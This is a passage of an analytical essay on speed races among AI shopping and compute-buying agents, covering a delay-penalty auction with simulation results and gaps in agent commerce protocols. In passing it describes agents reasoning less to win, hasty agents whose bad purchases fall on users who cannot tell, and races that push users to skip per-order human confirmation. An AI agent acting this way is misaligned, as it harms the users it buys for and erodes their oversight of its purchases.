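| 2 | 120 | 30 | 26.8 | 116.5 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 70.1 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 80 | 2 | 72.4 | 79.8 |

The items go to bidders 1 and 2 under the small penalty, and to bidders 3 and 4, who value them least, under the large one.

Alqithami proves that only this exponential form keeps the total penalty unchanged when a delay is split into two parts. The paper also proves that bidders can't gain by misstating what the item is worth to them, as long as arrival times are fixed. The winner's value is guaranteed to be at least e^(−λΔ) times the highest value among the bids that arrived in time, where Δ is the largest gap between arrivals. With the small penalty and a typical gap of 51 milliseconds on a simulated satellite network, the guarantee is 95%. For AI agents whose bids arrive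 three seconds apart, the same penalty would guarantee only 5%. Restoring the 95% guarantee would require cutting the penalty to about 1.7% per second.

The condition that arrival times are fixed is a serious limit. In the two-bidder example, suppose the distant bidder offers only 70. The nearby bidder scores 60.7 and loses. If it had sent its bid 10 milliseconds later, it would have scored 100, won, and paid 70 for something worth 100 to it. Alqithami proves that such gains from arriving later are possible. Bidders would then try to bid just before the clearing time, and a fast, predictable connection would let them wait longer, so the auction could still produce a speed race.

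Alqithami proposes that the network operator measure delays and tie each bid to a known entry point. This approach suits a satellite on a known orbit better than an AI agent, whose response time depends largely on how long it thinks.

The paper's tests simulated auctions with randomly drawn values of up to 1,000 and involved no AI agents. These are the results for 50 bidders on a network of 200 satellites.

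| Rule | Winner's value as a share of the highest | Gain from being faster | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear at once, without waiting | 50.5% | 314.95 | 18.65 ms |
| 10-millisecond batch | 71.0% | 235.24 | 28.65 ms |
| 50-millisecond batch | 99.4% | 1.56 | 66.24 ms |
| Wait for a common deadline | 99.9% | 0.026 | 69.21 ms |
| Alqithami's auction | 99.7% | 0.000 | 68.97 ms |

Alqithami presents the design as an alternative to holding bids back, but it finished only 0.24 milliseconds sooner than plain waiting because it also has to wait for the last bid. With 1,000 bidders, it finished slightly later. Under plain waiting, the remaining gain from speed was trivial for an item worth up to 1,000.

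The zero in the table is less impressive than it looks, because the rule nearly guarantees it. Any bidder that already meets the deadline lowers its own score by arriving sooner. The measure also leaves out gains from arriving later, which are this design's main weakness. Errors of up to 10 milliseconds in measuring delays made almost no difference, but the penalty is so small that 10 milliseconds changes a score by only about 1%.

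The design did worst on a simulated deep-space network, where arrivals were typically spread over 19 minutes. With ten bidders, the winner's value averaged 77% of the highest value. A bid that arrived ten seconds early kept less than 0.01% of its score, so arrival times could easily outweigh values. Agents that reply seconds or minutes apart would face the same problem unless the operator reduced the penalty to suit those gaps. For them, a batch with sealed bids and enough time to reply looks simpler and almost as good, and it gives agents no reason to bid late.

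### What agent protocols leave to the seller

Agents also need shared standards, or protocols, to trade across many platforms. Aldridge lists three. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Coinbase's x402 lets them pay, and a draft standard called ERC-8004 identifies them and records how they have behaved. Aldridge points out that none of the three determines who gets a resource when many agents want it.

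The protocols' own documents largely support this. Ethereum's *ERC 8004* sets up registries for agents' identities, clients' feedback and independent checks of agents' work, and leaves payments to other systems. Cloudflare lists two ways to pay with x402, either a fixed amount or a charge based on use, up to a maximum the buyer approves. Buyers do not bid against each other in either. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, an open standard created with OpenAI and Meta, covers product lists, shopping carts, checkout and payment.

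The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) comes closest to addressing speed races among agents. UCP's *Checkout Capability* defines a standard error message for an item that is out of stock, and a checkout session expires after six hours by default. UCP appears to let each shop decide which of two buyers gets the last item and whether an open session reserves it. If sessions reserve stock, agents gain by opening one first and could hold the item for hours without buying it. Otherwise, the first agent to complete the purchase gets the item.

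UCP also supports back-in-stock alerts. Such an alert works like public news on an exchange, since every agent that receives it can respond at once and only the first few will get the item.

Speed races could discourage human oversight. Under UCP, a person must confirm each order on a trusted screen unless the platform supports an extension for authorising purchases in advance. Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to confirm an order and an agent with advance permission takes one second. If the shop sells to whoever finishes first, users who want scarce items have a reason to authorise purchases in advance instead of confirming each order.

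The protocols do not have to solve this. Shops have always chosen how to sell scarce goods, and a payment system can work well without running auctions. Aldridge has developed a method for allocating goods among agents, and so has an interest in emphasising the gap. Researchers have started to fill it. Tomašev and colleagues mention Agent Exchange, a proposed platform that would auction work to teams of agents much as websites auction advertising space. But if a shop does not choose a rule, its software will probably handle requests one at a time as they arrive, the rule that started the race on stock exchanges.

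The identity standard would not be enough for the equal-budget auctions either, because its registry gives each agent an identifier but does not verify that different agents belong to different people. According to Ethereum's text, fake identities could still inflate an agent's reputation.

### How far the comparison with trading holds

Language models usually take seconds to respond, and the time varies from one request to the next. This weakens the case for a rule against speed races, because when response times vary by a second or more, a lead of a few microseconds almost never decides who wins and so isn't worth buying. Larger gains in speed are often useful in themselves, since someone waiting for an answer benefits if it takes three seconds instead of ten.

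But an agent can use its model beforehand to decide what it wants and how much it will pay, then leave a simple program to send the order within milliseconds. Taking a machine at a listed price requires no more thought than sniping a share. Where agents can prepare this way, the case for a rule is about as strong as on an exchange.

The ways agents can become faster strengthen the case for rules against speed races. One way is to use more computing power, which is especially wasteful when computing power is also the prize. If the five agents in the contest described at the beginning competed for 100 hours of machine time and used machine time to race, they would together use 80 hours to win 100.

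Agents can also reply sooner by reasoning less. Suppose a good purchase gains an agent $10 and a bad one loses it $10. A careful agent is right 90% of the time and makes $8 on average, while a hasty one is right 75% of the time and makes $5. Two careful agents that are equally likely to get a deal average $4 each. If one becomes hasty and always replies first, it averages $5 and the other earns nothing. The other then does better by becoming hasty too, which leaves each with an average of $2.50. A deadline that gives both enough time to reason would return each agent's average to $4.

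Mistakes limit this race somewhat. If the hasty agent in the example were right only 51.7% of the time, as GPT-5.6 Sol was at low reasoning effort in Li and colleagues' shopping tests, it would earn only 34 cents and do better to share deals with a careful rival. The limit disappears if someone else bears the losses, such as a user who cannot tell that the agent chose badly.

Differences in quality weaken the case for a simple batch auction. One price can clear the market for a company's ordinary shares because they are all alike, but rented machines differ in memory, location and starting time. An agent that needs a lot of memory may not want the machine that another agent needs within a minute, so the two have no reason to race each other. Sellers can also compete on quality instead of speed, unless first-proposal bias leads buyers to take whichever offer arrives first.

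Agents race again when they want the same thing. Aldridge gives an example in which three agents rank three products in the same order. One of them has to take the worst product, and no assignment leaves all three better off than they would be on average with a random draw. Agents that run on the same model might often share a ranking like this. A single price for all three products would not help, because every agent would still want the best one.

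A platform could instead match agents with products. In Aldridge's method, each agent reports how much it cares about a few features, such as price or battery life, because ranking hundreds of products would take much more work. The platform then scores products on the combination of features in which they vary most and sorts agents and products to match them. Speed doesn't affect the result, but an agent can sometimes gain by misreporting what it wants.

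Agents can also leave a marketplace whose rules slow them down, and who leaves depends on who loses money in the speed race. Suppose a provider lists a machine at $2 an hour and rising demand then pushes its value to $3. If the first request wins, the fastest agent gains the extra dollar. In a batch auction, competing agents bid the price up to nearly $3, so the provider gains most of that dollar. Providers therefore have a reason to prefer batch auctions, and agents that need machines may have to follow them.

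Urgent buyers have the opposite interest. Aldridge reports a simulation of 20,000 traders in which an ordinary order book produced 52% more total benefit than a batch auction, partly because batching made even the most urgent traders wait. If only one marketplace adopted batches, it could lose urgent buyers to a rival that sold immediately. And if racing agents congest a network that others use, neither the provider nor the winning agent bears most of the harm, so the harm gives neither much reason to choose a stricter marketplace. The ease of switching marketplaces is therefore a reason to apply a rule to all of them rather than to just one.
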